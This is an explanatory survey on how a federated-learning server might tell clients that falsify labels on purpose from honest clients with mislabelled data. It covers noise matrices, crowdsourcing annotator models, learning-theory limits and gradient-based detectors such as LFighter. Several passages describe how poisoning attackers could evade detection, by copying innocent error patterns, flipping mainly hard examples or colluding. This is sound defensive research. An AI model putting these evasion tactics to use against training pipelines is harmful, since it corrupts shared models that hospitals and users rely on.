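# Telling malicious label falsification from honest labelling error in federated learning

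## Federated learning, wrong labels and the question of intent

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the result, and a coordinating server combines these results into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the basic method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They meant the method for phones, which hold data that are useful for training but often too private or too bulky to copy to a data centre. Google now uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard and Apple uses it in QuickType, and researchers have proposed it for health records, drug discovery and insurance risk.

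Much of this training depends on labels. A label is the class that a person or program has assigned to an example, such as "tremor" or "no tremor" for a recording of a patient's hand. Some labels are wrong, and the server cannot see the labels to check them. A client with many wrong labels may be a mistaken client, which is honest but lacks the skill or tools for the task. It may also be a malicious client, which mislabels examples on purpose to damage or steer the shared model. *FOCUS* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) posed the problem of telling the two apart.

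### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey that grew out of a workshop at Google, divide a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients that are available, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. These clients download the current model and a training program.
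3. Each client trains the model on its own data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that bring the output closer to the client's labels.
4. The server collects the clients' updates, that is, the changes each client has made to the parameters, and combines them.
5. The server applies the combined change to the shared model, and the next round begins.

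Wrong labels cause harm in step 3, because training adjusts the parameters to fit whatever labels the client has. When the clients are phones, a round typically includes 50 to 5,000 devices out of millions, and a given phone will probably take part only once. A federation of hospitals or companies has perhaps 2 to 100 members, and the same members can take part in many rounds.

The usual rule for step 4 is federated averaging, from the 2016 paper. It is still the standard starting point: Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, train with it. For $M$ clients the rule is

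$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\frac{n_1\theta_1+n_2\theta_2+\dots+n_M\theta_M}{n_1+n_2+\dots+n_M} .$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the model that client $k$ returns at the end of the round, $n_k$ is the number of training examples the client holds, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is the new shared model. A client's weight depends only on how much data it has.

Suppose three hospitals hold 600, 300 and 100 scans, and consider a single parameter that stands at 0.40. Hospital A returns 0.50 and hospital B returns 0.60. Hospital C, most of whose labels are wrong, returns −0.20. The new value is

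$$0.6\times0.50+0.3\times0.60+0.1\times(-0.20)=0.46 .$$

Without C, the new value would have been about 0.53. Relative to 0.40, A and B together raise the parameter by 0.12 and C lowers it by 0.06, so a hospital with a tenth of the data cancels half of the others' contribution. The server cannot see the scans to count them, and if it accepts a false report of 900 scans from C, the new value drops to 0.17. The arithmetic is the same whether C's doctors are inexperienced or C is an attacker.

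### What the server can see

An update is a long list of numbers that mixes the effects of all the client's examples and labels. A shift in a parameter may come from wrong labels or from unusual scans with correct ones. Avent and colleagues point out that the server cannot directly detect even a crude fault in a client's data, such as images with inverted pixels.

Sometimes the server can see only the combined update, because the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol already in use with phones. In the example, the server would learn that the parameter should rise by 0.06, but not that C's update would have lowered it. Methods for judging individual clients therefore tend to assume that secure aggregation is not in use. Chen and colleagues present their method for unencrypted updates and leave secure aggregation to be added later.

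Even a server that sees every update has trouble interpreting them, because clients differ for innocent reasons. Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution, and client data almost never are. If $P_i(x,y)$ is the distribution of features $x$ and labels $y$ at client $i$, the data are non-IID when $P_i\neq P_j$ for some clients $i$ and $j$. Avent and colleagues classify the ways this happens. The features can differ, as when people write the same word with a different slant. The mix of labels can differ, as with kangaroos, which live only in Australia and in zoos. The same label can cover different-looking things, such as houses in different countries, and some clients have far more data than others.

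In their remaining case, the same features can carry different labels at different clients, so $P_i(y\mid x)$ itself varies. Two people may disagree about whether a sentence sounds positive because their tastes or regional usage differ, without either making an error. A server that treats the majority's labels as the truth will count the minority's as wrong.

A client whose labels are almost all correct can still look odd from the server's side. *AntiFLipper* (2025), a defence against falsified labels, acknowledges that its own scores have this problem, since an honest client may report low accuracy merely because of the examples in its dataset.

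### Where wrong labels come from

*FNBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares eighteen training methods on wrongly labelled data, lists the usual sources of wrong labels. The most obvious is limited expertise. Medical images need specialists to label them, but a client on a small budget may use crowd workers instead. Chen and colleagues give the example of small hospitals, which misdiagnose more often than large, well-staffed ones. One of their two datasets, recordings of tremor in Parkinson's patients, comes from two top-tier hospitals and a lower-tier one whose doctors tend to have less experience.

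Automatic labelling is another source of wrong labels. A client may gather pictures from the web and use keywords in the surrounding text as labels, or let an imperfect model label most of its data. In Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping sites labelled from such keywords, about 39% of the labels are wrong.

Another cause of wrong labels is low effort. Clients that get little reward for taking part have little reason to label well, and some become free riders, who contribute coarse, low-quality labels. The last cause is attack, in which a client intentionally supplies bad data.

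Free riders are hard to classify as either honest or malicious. A free rider may know that its labels are poor, but it does not want to harm the model, since it presumably hopes to benefit from it. It is therefore not malicious by the definition above, but whether it is honest is harder to say. A server operator who detected a free rider would still have to decide how to treat it.

The amount of error is also weak evidence of intent. To represent human error, Jiang and colleagues use a version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten everyday classes such as cats and trucks, with labels from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They chose the noisiest version available, in which 40% of the labels are wrong, but no attacker was involved.

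### Noise and attack as formulas

Researchers seldom know which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so in most experiments they corrupt the labels of a clean dataset by rule. A noise matrix describes the result. Its entry $T_k(j\mid c)$ is the probability that client $k$ assigns label $j$ to an example whose true class is $c$. Let $C$ be the number of classes and $\rho$ the share of labels that the rule makes wrong.

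In *symmetric noise* the errors spread evenly over all the other classes:

$$T(c\mid c)=1-\rho,\qquad T(j\mid c)=\frac{\rho}{C-1}\quad\text{for } j\neq c .$$

In *pair-flip noise* every class $c$ has a single wrong class $t(c)$ that receives all its errors:

$$T(c\mid c)=1-\rho,\qquad T(t(c)\mid c)=\rho .$$

With ten classes and $\rho=0.4$, a picture of a cat keeps the label "cat" 60% of the time under both symmetric and pair-flip noise. Symmetric noise gives it each of the nine other labels 4.4% of the time, while pair-flip noise gives it the same wrong label, such as "dog", 40% of the time.

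Peng and colleagues treat pair flips and symmetric noise as the two ends of one family, in which a class is mislabelled as each of $\ell_k$ wrong classes with probability $\rho/\ell_k$. Setting $\ell_k=1$ gives a pair flip, and $\ell_k=C-1$ gives symmetric noise. They let the number and choice of wrong classes vary between clients, so pooling the clients hides each one's pattern of errors. In their CIFAR-10 set-up, nine of the twenty clients had a single wrong class for each true class, but when all clients were pooled, the most common wrong label for a class accounted for an average of only 33% of its errors.

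In a *label flipping* attack, a malicious client deliberately changes the labels of its own examples and then trains in the ordinary way. The rule for choosing the new labels varies between papers. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) has the attacker move examples from one chosen class to another, for instance from "spam" to "non-spam". Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, change class $c$ to $C-c-1$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With ten classes numbered from 0, that swaps 0 with 9, 1 with 8, and so on to 4 with 5. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) uses a cyclic shift, $y \leftarrow y+1 \bmod C$, so 0 becomes 1 and 9 becomes 0. In *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*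 (2022), the attackers relabel their data uniformly at random.

| Rule | As noise | As attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random class, equal chances | Symmetric noise (Jiang and colleagues) | Untargeted label flip (*Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*) |
| One fixed wrong class for each true class | Pair-flip noise (Jiang and colleagues) | $C-c-1$ (Kritharakis and colleagues); cyclic shift (*Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*) |

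The overlap is close to exact. A cyclic shift of every label is pair-flip noise with $\rho=1$, and so is the $C-c-1$ rule when the number of classes is even. (When it is odd, the middle class keeps its label.)

### The question, and two literatures

The abstract of *FOCUS* groups annotators' skill, their biases and "malicious tampering" together as causes of label noise, and the method lowers the weight of any client whose labels score badly, whatever the reason. The paper separates the causes only in its closing paragraph, where Chen and colleagues ask how to distinguish "clients who maliciously attack the FL system by faking their labels" from clients with "genuine difficulties in providing correct labels". They write that the answer "affects how these clients should be dealt with" and say they will study the question next.

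To protect the model from wrong labels, the server may not need to know whether they are malicious. Avent and colleagues had suggested a few weeks earlier that noisy labels are "mild forms" of poisoning, the general term for attacks through training data or updates. A defence that withstands the worst attacker should then also withstand an incompetent annotator. They had doubts about this, since no such defence had been shown to work in federated learning and any that did might need too much computation. They also warned that models tend to discard updates far from the median, which can shut out honest users with unusual data. Even a perfect defence would protect only the model. It would leave open whether to help the client, warn it or expel it, the question Chen and colleagues had raised.

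Most later research assumes an answer to the question of intent, and work on label noise assumes good faith. Peng and colleagues describe each client by a "labeling signature", which combines its mix of classes with its noise matrix. They treat labelling errors as habits, such as labelling pictures of dogs "cat", and do not discuss malice in the main text.

In their work on poisoning, Kritharakis and colleagues divide clients into honest ones, which submit the update they computed, and malicious or "Byzantine" ones, which may submit anything. Their server sorts the updates into two groups by how well each performs on trusted data, and treats the clients in the worse group as malicious. A client that mislabels its data by mistake is honest under this definition, but its update may well perform badly enough to be placed in the worse group.

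"Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where it describes a participant that may fail in arbitrary ways, through breakdown or hostility. Jiang and colleagues use the word in roughly this older sense when they write that clients with high noise rates "can be seen as byzantine clients". That is reasonable for testing whether robust aggregation rules cope with bad labels, but it does not separate malicious clients from mistaken ones. The training procedure cannot separate them either, because a label flipper also trains faithfully on the labels it has falsified. The two differ in how their labels became wrong, which happened before the first round of training.

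Some papers include both honest errors and malicious falsification. *Federated Learning with Energy-Based Structured Probabilistic Inference* (2026) gives 30% of clients random errors in 50% or 80% of their labels. In a separate experiment, it makes 20% of clients malicious, and in one attack these clients relabel class 1 as class 0. Neither experiment includes both kinds of client, so neither tests whether a server could tell them apart.

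Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Federated learning with noisy labels*, review the label-noise side and sort it into four groups:

- *Sample-wise* methods work on single examples at the client, and drop the suspect ones, give them less weight or correct their labels.
- *Client-wise* methods select or weight whole clients by their estimated reliability.
- *Model-wise* methods change the training objective so that the model is slower to memorise wrong labels.
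- *Benchmark-wise* studies build common tests, *FNBench* among them.

The methods are grouped by the point at which they intervene, regardless of what caused the errors. Attacks are mentioned once as a source of wrong labels, in a passing remark that an attack, like crowdsourcing, may leave every client with some wrong labels.

The review's section on future directions does not mention intent or malice. For sample-wise methods, Dong and colleagues recommend better ways to tell wrongly labelled examples from correctly labelled but hard ones. For model-wise methods, they recommend reducing bias from local training and making more use of noisy examples, and for benchmarks, more realistic noise and a wider range of tasks. They come closest to the question of intent when discussing client-wise methods. They say reliability scores are hard to interpret and suggest explaining them with tools such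 as Shapley values, which divide the credit for a result among its contributors. A Shapley value could show how much a hospital's data had helped or hurt the shared model, but not why the hospital's labels were wrong.

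## What a pattern of wrong labels can show about its cause

A server that could inspect a client's dataset might build a noise matrix, a complete record of which classes the client confuses, in which direction and how often. The matrix sometimes rules out a particular cause, but even a perfectly known matrix can fit both an honest client and an attacker.

### Four clients and their noise matrices

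For example, a group of hospitals might label scans as normal, benign or malignant. In the matrices below, rows are the true classes and columns are the labels a hospital assigns, both in that order, and each row sums to 1.

$$T_{\text{guess}}=\begin{pmatrix}1/3&1/3&1/3\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\1/3&1/3&1/3\end{pmatrix}\qquad T_{\text{confuse}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.7&0.3\\0&0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

$$T_{\text{swap}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad T_{\text{flip}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

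The hospital behind $T_{\text{guess}}$ assigns labels without looking at the scans, so the matrix's rows are all the same. The hospital behind $T_{\text{confuse}}$ recognises normal scans but mislabels 30% of tumours. The staff behind $T_{\text{swap}}$ recognise every scan, but they have misread the instructions and enter the code for "malignant" when they mean "benign", and vice versa. The last matrix comes from an attacker that changes every label to the next class.

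These matrices look quite different, but an attacker does not have to produce $T_{\text{flip}}$. An attacker might well do harm by labelling malignant tumours benign and benign ones malignant, which gives exactly $T_{\text{swap}}$. With only two classes, there is just one way to flip every label, so an attacker that does so always has the same matrix as an honest client whose codes are reversed.

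The server has to estimate the matrix from examples whose true class it knows. Suppose it has 50 benign scans and the hospital mislabels 30% of such scans on average. The standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so an estimate anywhere from 17% to 43% would be unsurprising. With ten classes, the server would need 50 examples for each of the matrix's ten rows.

### Why identical errors cannot be separated

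Let $X$ be a client's inputs, $Y$ its labels and $\theta$ the model it receives from the server. Let $R$ stand for the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. A client that trains as instructed sends back the update

$$\Delta=F(\theta,X,Y,R),$$

where $F$ is the training program the server sent out. The client's intentions do not appear in this formula. They can affect the update only by affecting the labels.

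Now compare a mistaken client with a malicious one that has the same inputs and the same rule of error. To a scan $x$ of true class $c$, both assign the label $j$ with the same probability $T(j\mid c,x)$. Their labels then have the same distribution, and so do their updates. The two updates may still differ by chance. But let $S$ be any statistic the server might compute from an update, and let $A$ be the set of values that would set off an alarm. Then

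$$P(S(\Delta)\in A\mid\text{malicious})=P(S(\Delta)\in A\mid\text{mistaken}).$$

A test that catches 90% of such attackers therefore also flags as malicious 90% of the mistaken clients that make the same errors. A more complex statistic does not help, because it is still a function of the update. More rounds do not help either if both clients keep the same labels throughout, since the whole sequence of updates has the same distribution for both. Even a server that broke the privacy rules and read the scans and labels would be no better able to tell the two clients apart.

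The pattern of errors can still be evidence when some patterns are more common among attackers than among honest clients. Suppose 100 clients have many wrong labels, and 90 of them are mistaken and 10 are malicious. If 2 of the mistaken clients have reversed their codes and 5 of the malicious ones flip every label, a client with every label flipped is malicious with probability 5/7, or about 71%. If confusing software has led 20 of the mistaken clients to reverse their codes, the probability drops to 5/25, or 20%. The matrix is the same in both cases, so the server has to learn from some other source how often honest clients make this error. An attacker that knows which patterns the server treats as innocent can also adopt one of them.

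The server can separate the two clients only if at least one assumption of the argument fails. The rules of error may differ, for example if the attacker mislabels scans that no honest doctor would get wrong. The inputs may differ if the attacker invents examples or copies some of its scans many times, though honest clients' inputs also differ from one another. The attacker may also depart from the training program, for example by multiplying its update by ten, which leaves a trace that wrong labels alone would not.

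The argument also applies only to clients examined one at a time, with labels that don't change. Attackers who coordinate might each pass for a mistaken client but look suspicious as a group. Shared errors are still ambiguous, since hospitals that bought the same faulty labelling software would have them too. Labels may also change over time, for example if a client corrects its codes after a warning. The server may also have information from outside training, such as a hospital's written instructions to its staff.

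### Scoring below chance

Labelling much less accurately than chance rules out a simple lack of skill. When there are two equally common classes, a client that knows nothing about the task can guess and be right half the time. To do much worse, it normally needs some information about the right answers.

Suppose the server sends a client 40 scans with known answers, 20 with a tumour and 20 without, and the client labels only 8 of them correctly. If each guess is independent, the probability that a guesser gets 8 or fewer right is

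$$P(K\le 8)=\sum_{i=0}^{8}\binom{40}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{40}=\frac{100{,}146{,}724}{2^{40}}\approx 0.00009,$$

or about 1 in 11,000. Even among 1,000 guessers, there would be only a 9% chance that any of them scored so low.

The even split between the classes matters because, if 34 of the 40 scans showed a tumour, a client that labelled them all "no tumour" without looking at them would get only 6 right.

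A score of 8 does not prove malice. A hospital that recognises 80% of the scans correctly but has its two codes reversed would be expected to score 8 out of 40. An honest client that has learned a misleading rule, such as taking a harmless shadow for a tumour, would also do very badly if the test happened to contain many such shadows.

A good score does not prove that a client is honest either. An attacker that flips 30% of its labels gets about 28 of the 40 right, about as many as an honest client of modest ability. Even an attacker that flips 80% scores 8 or fewer only about 59% of the time.

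The test also weakens as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, a guesser gets only 4 out of 40 right on average, and gets none right 1.5% of the time. A client would have to be wrong 89 times in a row to give evidence against guessing as strong as 8 right out of 40 on a two-class task. With many classes, it is more useful to look at which wrong labels the client gives. A client that calls every cat a dog and every dog a frog is clearly not guessing, although it may have misread the list of labels by mistake.

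### How crowdsourcing research models annotators

In crowdsourcing, a requester pays strangers to label data over the internet, and researchers have had to deal with unreliable workers from the start. Unlike a federated server, the requester can give the same item to several workers and compare their answers.

The standard model comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which deals with errors in patient records. The model estimates each observer's error rates when the patient's true response is unknown. The calculation starts from a provisional answer for every item, such as the majority vote. It uses these answers to estimate a noise matrix for each observer, then uses the matrices to revise the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable. These two steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

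A federated server cannot copy this method directly, because each client labels only its own data. The server would have to send a common set of items to many clients. Even then, if most clients made the same error, the calculation would start from wrong majority answers.

Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, used the same model to decide which annotators to keep. For two classes, they describe an annotator by two numbers. The sensitivity $\alpha$ is the probability that the annotator labels a positive item as positive, and the specificity $\beta$ is the probability that the annotator labels a negative item as negative. If

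$$\alpha+\beta-1=0,$$

the labels do not depend on the true class, and Raykar and Yu call the annotator a spammer. The spammer may not understand the criteria, may not look at the items or may be a bot. If $\alpha+\beta-1$ is negative, they call the annotator malicious. The word is misleading for present purposes, since an honest hospital with its codes reversed has $\alpha=\beta=0$ and is as "malicious" as an annotator can be.

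Raykar and Yu rank annotators by the square of this quantity, so someone who is always wrong scores 1, just like someone who is always right. For $C$ classes, the score measures how far the rows of the noise matrix differ from one another:

$$S=\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c<c'}\sum_{j}\bigl(T(j\mid c)-T(j\mid c')\bigr)^2 .$$

Applied to the hospitals above, with 80% of scans normal, 10% benign and 10% malignant, it gives the following results.

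| Client | Correct labels | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Careful client | 100% | 1 |
| Guesser | 33% | 0 |
| Client that labels every scan "normal" | 80% | 0 |
| Client that confuses benign and malignant | 94% | 0.58 |
| Client that has swapped two codes | 80% | 1 |
| Attacker that moves every label on by one | 0% | 1 |

The attacker gets the maximum score, while the honest hospital that finds tumours difficult gets 0.58. This is reasonable because the score measures how much the labels reveal about the true classes to someone who knows how to interpret them. Raykar and Yu's algorithm removes spammers and keeps "malicious" annotators, because the estimation method can reverse their labels.

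Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, similarly distinguished bias, which a requester can undo, from error, which they cannot. The lecture slides *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011) give an example from a project to rate websites as suitable for general audiences (G), parental guidance (P), restricted (R) or pornographic (X). About 85% of the sites were G and 5% were in each of the other classes. A spammer who rated everything G was therefore wrong only 15% of the time, while the chief executive of AdSafe, the company involved, was wrong 73% of the time.

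The chief executive was simply strict, and rated 80% of the G sites as P and all the P sites as R. Anyone who knows this can read the executive's P ratings as G. Only the R ratings remain ambiguous, since half of the sites rated R are really P. On these figures, the correction would reduce the executive's error rate from 73% to 5%, while the spammer's would stay at 15%.

Labels that are always wrong can be fully corrected, at least when there are two classes. *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems* (Tarable, Nordio and colleagues, 2016) leaves malicious workers out of its model because a worker who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention, Task Difficulty* (2013) uses this idea by giving suspected adversaries negative weights, so that their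 vote for an answer counts against it. On a dataset of handwritten digits, this worked better than the alternatives when the workers were fairly accurate on average, but other methods did better when average accuracy was low.

Attackers can still do harm, because the server can reverse a client's labels only if it knows the client's rule and the client sticks to it. An attacker who expects this can assign labels at random, which puts it in the same position as the spammer. Whether errors can be corrected is therefore a poor guide to intent. Honest misunderstandings and crude attacks can both be fully corrected, while honest guesswork and more careful attacks cannot.

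*Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) proposes two algorithms meant to identify adversaries without assuming any particular strategy. In its model, honest workers follow some common probabilistic rule, such as being right with a fixed probability on every task, and all other workers are adversaries. Since most workers are honest, adversaries should be outliers. The simpler algorithm looks for them by penalising disagreement. If nine workers answer yes and one answers no, each of the nine gets a penalty of 1/9 and the dissenter gets a penalty of 1. A worker's score is their average penalty over the tasks on which the workers disagreed.

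An honest worker who makes many mistakes also disagrees with the majority, and Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge that such workers are difficult to tell from adversaries. They studied adversaries who answer yes to everything, and proved that with enough data their algorithm correctly classifies all of these adversaries and the honest workers of above-average reliability. The guarantee does not cover the less reliable honest workers, who correspond to mistaken clients in federated learning.

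Organised adversaries can defeat the simpler algorithm. If five honest workers and six colluding adversaries label every task, and the adversaries always give the same wrong answer, each honest worker gets a penalty of 1/5 and each adversary only 1/6. Jagabathula and colleagues designed a second algorithm that is harder to manipulate, but they also proved a limit on any method of this kind. Even if the honest workers never make a mistake, a group of adversaries can choose its answers so that nobody can do better than chance at telling it from an equally large group of honest workers. This result is stronger than the argument about identical errors, because here only one group makes errors.

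Removing outliers is still worthwhile in practice. On five real crowdsourcing datasets, Jagabathula and colleagues discarded up to ten workers and improved the accuracy of the inferred answers by 9.8% on average. This is evidence that those workers' labels did harm, but not that the workers intended it. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, a later paper, gives an algorithm that estimates every worker's error probability even if almost half of the workers collude and choose their errors freely. A requester could use it to learn quite precisely how often each worker is wrong, but not the cause of the errors.

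*Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues, 2015) defines workers as malicious if they have ulterior motives that conflict with the instructions, and as untrustworthy if they fail a simple check. It notes that an untrustworthy worker need not be malicious. In its survey of 1,000 workers, 432 failed at least one of two easy attention checks. That is too many to dismiss as rare accidents, but the checks alone do not show how many were cheating. The survey was in English, the largest group of workers came from India, and the platform could only infer a worker's command of English from their country.

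To learn more about workers' motives, Gadiraju and colleagues asked them open-ended questions about their recent tasks, and experts sorted the workers by hand into types of behaviour. A federated server receives no comparable written answers. Gadiraju and colleagues also define malice more broadly than is usual in federated learning, because they include workers who rush through a task for the money and who resemble free riders more than attackers.

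### What human errors look like in CIFAR-10N

Most of these models give each annotator a fixed error rate for each class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) found that real annotators are less regular. The paper introduced CIFAR-10N, the human-labelled version of CIFAR-10 that Jiang and colleagues later used. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of the 50,000 training images and were paid three cents for every ten images. The study rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern, so the data exclude the crudest spammers but still contain many careless labels.

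A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time. Taking the majority of the three labels cut the error rate to 9%. The 40% version deliberately uses a wrong label whenever any of the three is wrong. It is a useful stress test, but it exaggerates how often an ordinary worker errs.

Workers mostly confuse classes that look alike. They mix up trucks and automobiles far more often than other pairs, about 25–30% of the time, and they mistake animals for other animals. The remaining errors are spread thinly over all classes, so the overall matrix looks like a mixture of symmetric noise and confusion between similar classes. The confusion is also asymmetric, since workers prefer "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer".

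Errors also depend on the individual picture. All three workers were right on 60% of the images, compared with the 56% or so expected if they had made mistakes independently and every image were equally hard. The share was higher because mistakes were concentrated on the difficult images. Wei and colleagues tested this more formally by dividing the images of each class into five groups of similar pictures and comparing the error patterns between real and simulated labels. If errors depended only on the class, a difference as large as the one they found would have a probability of about $10^{-36}$.

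A server can look for simple label flipping by checking whether errors are as common on easy examples as on hard ones. An attacker who labels every truck as a frog mislabels clear pictures as readily as blurred ones, while an honest worker mostly mislabels the blurred ones. An honest client with a scrambled code list also mislabels clear pictures, though, so errors on easy examples are evidence against poor skill but don't rule out a misunderstanding.

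An attacker could avoid this pattern by flipping mainly the difficult pictures, and the attack might still do nearly as much damage. Wei and colleagues trained the same network on human labels and on simulated labels with the same noise matrix. At the 40% error rate, standard training reached about 78% accuracy with the human errors and 87% with the simulated ones. Networks also memorised the human errors more easily, probably because the mislabelled pictures look like the wrong class. The accuracy gap varied between training methods, and one method did slightly better on the human labels. Wei and colleagues trained on pooled data, so the gap could be smaller or larger in a federation.

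It is not always clear that the worker made an error. Some pictures in CIFAR-100N, the companion dataset with 100 classes, show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but workers tend to write "man". A server that compared their labels with the official ones would count a correct description as a mistake.

### How much error a learner can tolerate

Who chose the label errors matters even when the only goal is a good model. Learning theory makes this precise for two-class tasks in which a learner must, with high probability, find a rule that is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new examples.

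In the simplest noise model, chance alone decides whether to reverse a label, and it does so with the same probability $\eta$ for every example. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, showed that learning remains possible at any noise rate below one half, given enough data and computing time. To see why, take a rule that is wrong on a share $e$ of examples. It disagrees with the noisy label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. The rate of disagreement is

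$$e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta=\eta+e(1-2\eta).$$

When the noise rate $\eta$ is below one half, the true rule has the lowest rate of disagreement with the labels. With 40% noise, it disagrees with 40% of the labels, while a rule that is wrong on 10% of the examples disagrees with 42%. This difference persists as the data grows, but it is so small that the learner needs a lot of data to detect it.

Malicious errors are much harder to tolerate. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied an adversary who knows the true rule and the learner's method and can replace a random share of the examples with anything at all. No method can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if that share reaches

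$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For a target error of 10% the limit is about 9.1%, and for a target of 1% it is just under 1%.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose two rules differ only on one rare kind of scan, which makes up 10% of the honest data. Then 1,000 honest examples include 100 such scans, all correctly labelled. An adversary adds 100 more such scans with the opposite label. The learner now has 100 examples in favour of each rule, and would have the same evidence if the other rule were true. It can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error rate of 10%. The adversary needed 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1%.

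The comparison overstates the danger of label flipping, because the adversary in this model can change the inputs as well as the labels. In the example, it does damage by concentrating all its scans on the rare kind. An attacker who can change only labels, and whose scans are a representative 9.1% of the total, holds only 9.1% of the rare scans. Even if it mislabels all of them, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by ten to one.

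Client data are rarely spread evenly. If one hospital holds most of the scans of a rare disease, its labels largely determine what the model learns about that disease. Accidentally reversing the label codes at this hospital does the same damage as deliberately flipping the labels, and the other hospitals have too few examples to offset the wrong labels.

Honest errors can also break the rule that noise must stay below one half, because some examples are mislabelled more often than others. Wei and colleagues found that workers labelling CIFAR-100N chose a particular wrong label for "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar" more often than the right one. Collecting more labels from the same workers would only make the wrong label look more certain.

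## Detection from the statistics of model updates

In a real federation, the server has no noise matrix, so most detection methods search the clients' updates for unusual values. An update may contain millions of parameters, but wrong labels show most clearly in the small share that belongs to the network's last layer.

### The trace of a wrong label

A network that classifies pictures first reduces each picture to a list of features, $a$. The last layer then computes one score per class, $o_c=w_c\cdot a+b_c$, in which the weights $w_c$ and the bias $b_c$ belong to class $c$ alone. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

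$$p_c=\frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}} .$$

Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the client's label $y$:

$$L=-\log p_y=-o_y+\log\sum_j e^{o_j} .$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as a parameter rises, and training moves each parameter a small step the other way. For the bias of class $c$, differentiation gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_c}=\begin{cases}p_c-1 & \text{if } c=y\\ p_c-0 & \text{if } c\neq y.\end{cases}$$

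The gradient for the weights of class $c$ is the same number multiplied by the features $a$.

Suppose the model gives a picture of class A a probability of 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. With the label A, the bias gradients for A and B are −0.2 and +0.1, so training slightly raises A's bias and lowers B's. If the client relabels the picture as B, the gradients become +0.8 and −0.9, so training lowers A's bias and raises B's, in much larger steps. The bias gradients of all other classes stay the same.

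Relabelling a picture of class A as B adds 1 to the gradient for A's output bias and subtracts 1 from the gradient for B's, whatever the model predicted. If a client's average gradients on pictures of A would be −0.2 for A and +0.1 for B with correct labels, relabelling 30% of those pictures changes the averages to +0.1 for A and −0.2 for B. Even a partial flip can therefore reverse the direction in which both biases move.

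*Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, which introduced the LFighter defence, measured this effect in a network with 11 million parameters. One client trained the network twice on the same pictures, first with correct labels and then with every cat labelled "dog". The angle between the two complete updates was only 0.41 degrees. For the last-layer parameters of the cat and dog classes alone, the angle was 115 degrees and the mislabelled update was almost three times as large as the correct one.

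An honest client that mistakes the A for a B also produces gradients of +0.8 and −0.9. A correct label can produce the same gradients when the model is wrong, for example if the picture shows a B from an unfamiliar angle and the model still gives A a probability of 0.8. The last layer's gradients measure the disagreement between the client's label and the model's prediction, and either may be wrong.

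### Comparing clients with one another

The server can compare the clients' updates to judge whether a disagreement is unusual. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) extracted the relevant parameters from each update and applied principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the numbers vary most. Honest and malicious clients formed clearly separate groups when 2% to 20% of the clients were malicious. However, the 50 clients all held random samples of the same data, which made the honest ones unusually alike. The server also has to know which class is under attack, or try each class in turn.

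One of the attacks in these experiments relabelled dogs as cats. Tolpegin and colleagues included it because a model trained without any attack already misclassified 200 of the 1,000 dogs in the CIFAR-10 test set as cats. The same model misclassified only 16 airplanes as birds. A defence that reacts to dog-to-cat flips will probably also react to annotators who honestly mistake dogs for cats, which is one of the most natural errors in the dataset.

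LFighter finds the affected classes without being told. When client data are IID or only mildly skewed, it works as follows:

1. The server adds up the size of all clients' last-layer gradients for each class and picks the two classes with the largest totals.
2. It sorts the clients into two clusters according to their gradients for these two classes.
3. For each client, it finds the largest angle between that client's gradients and those of any other member of the cluster. The average of these angles is small if the cluster is tight.
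4. It multiplies the average by the cluster's share of the clients and excludes the cluster with the lower result.

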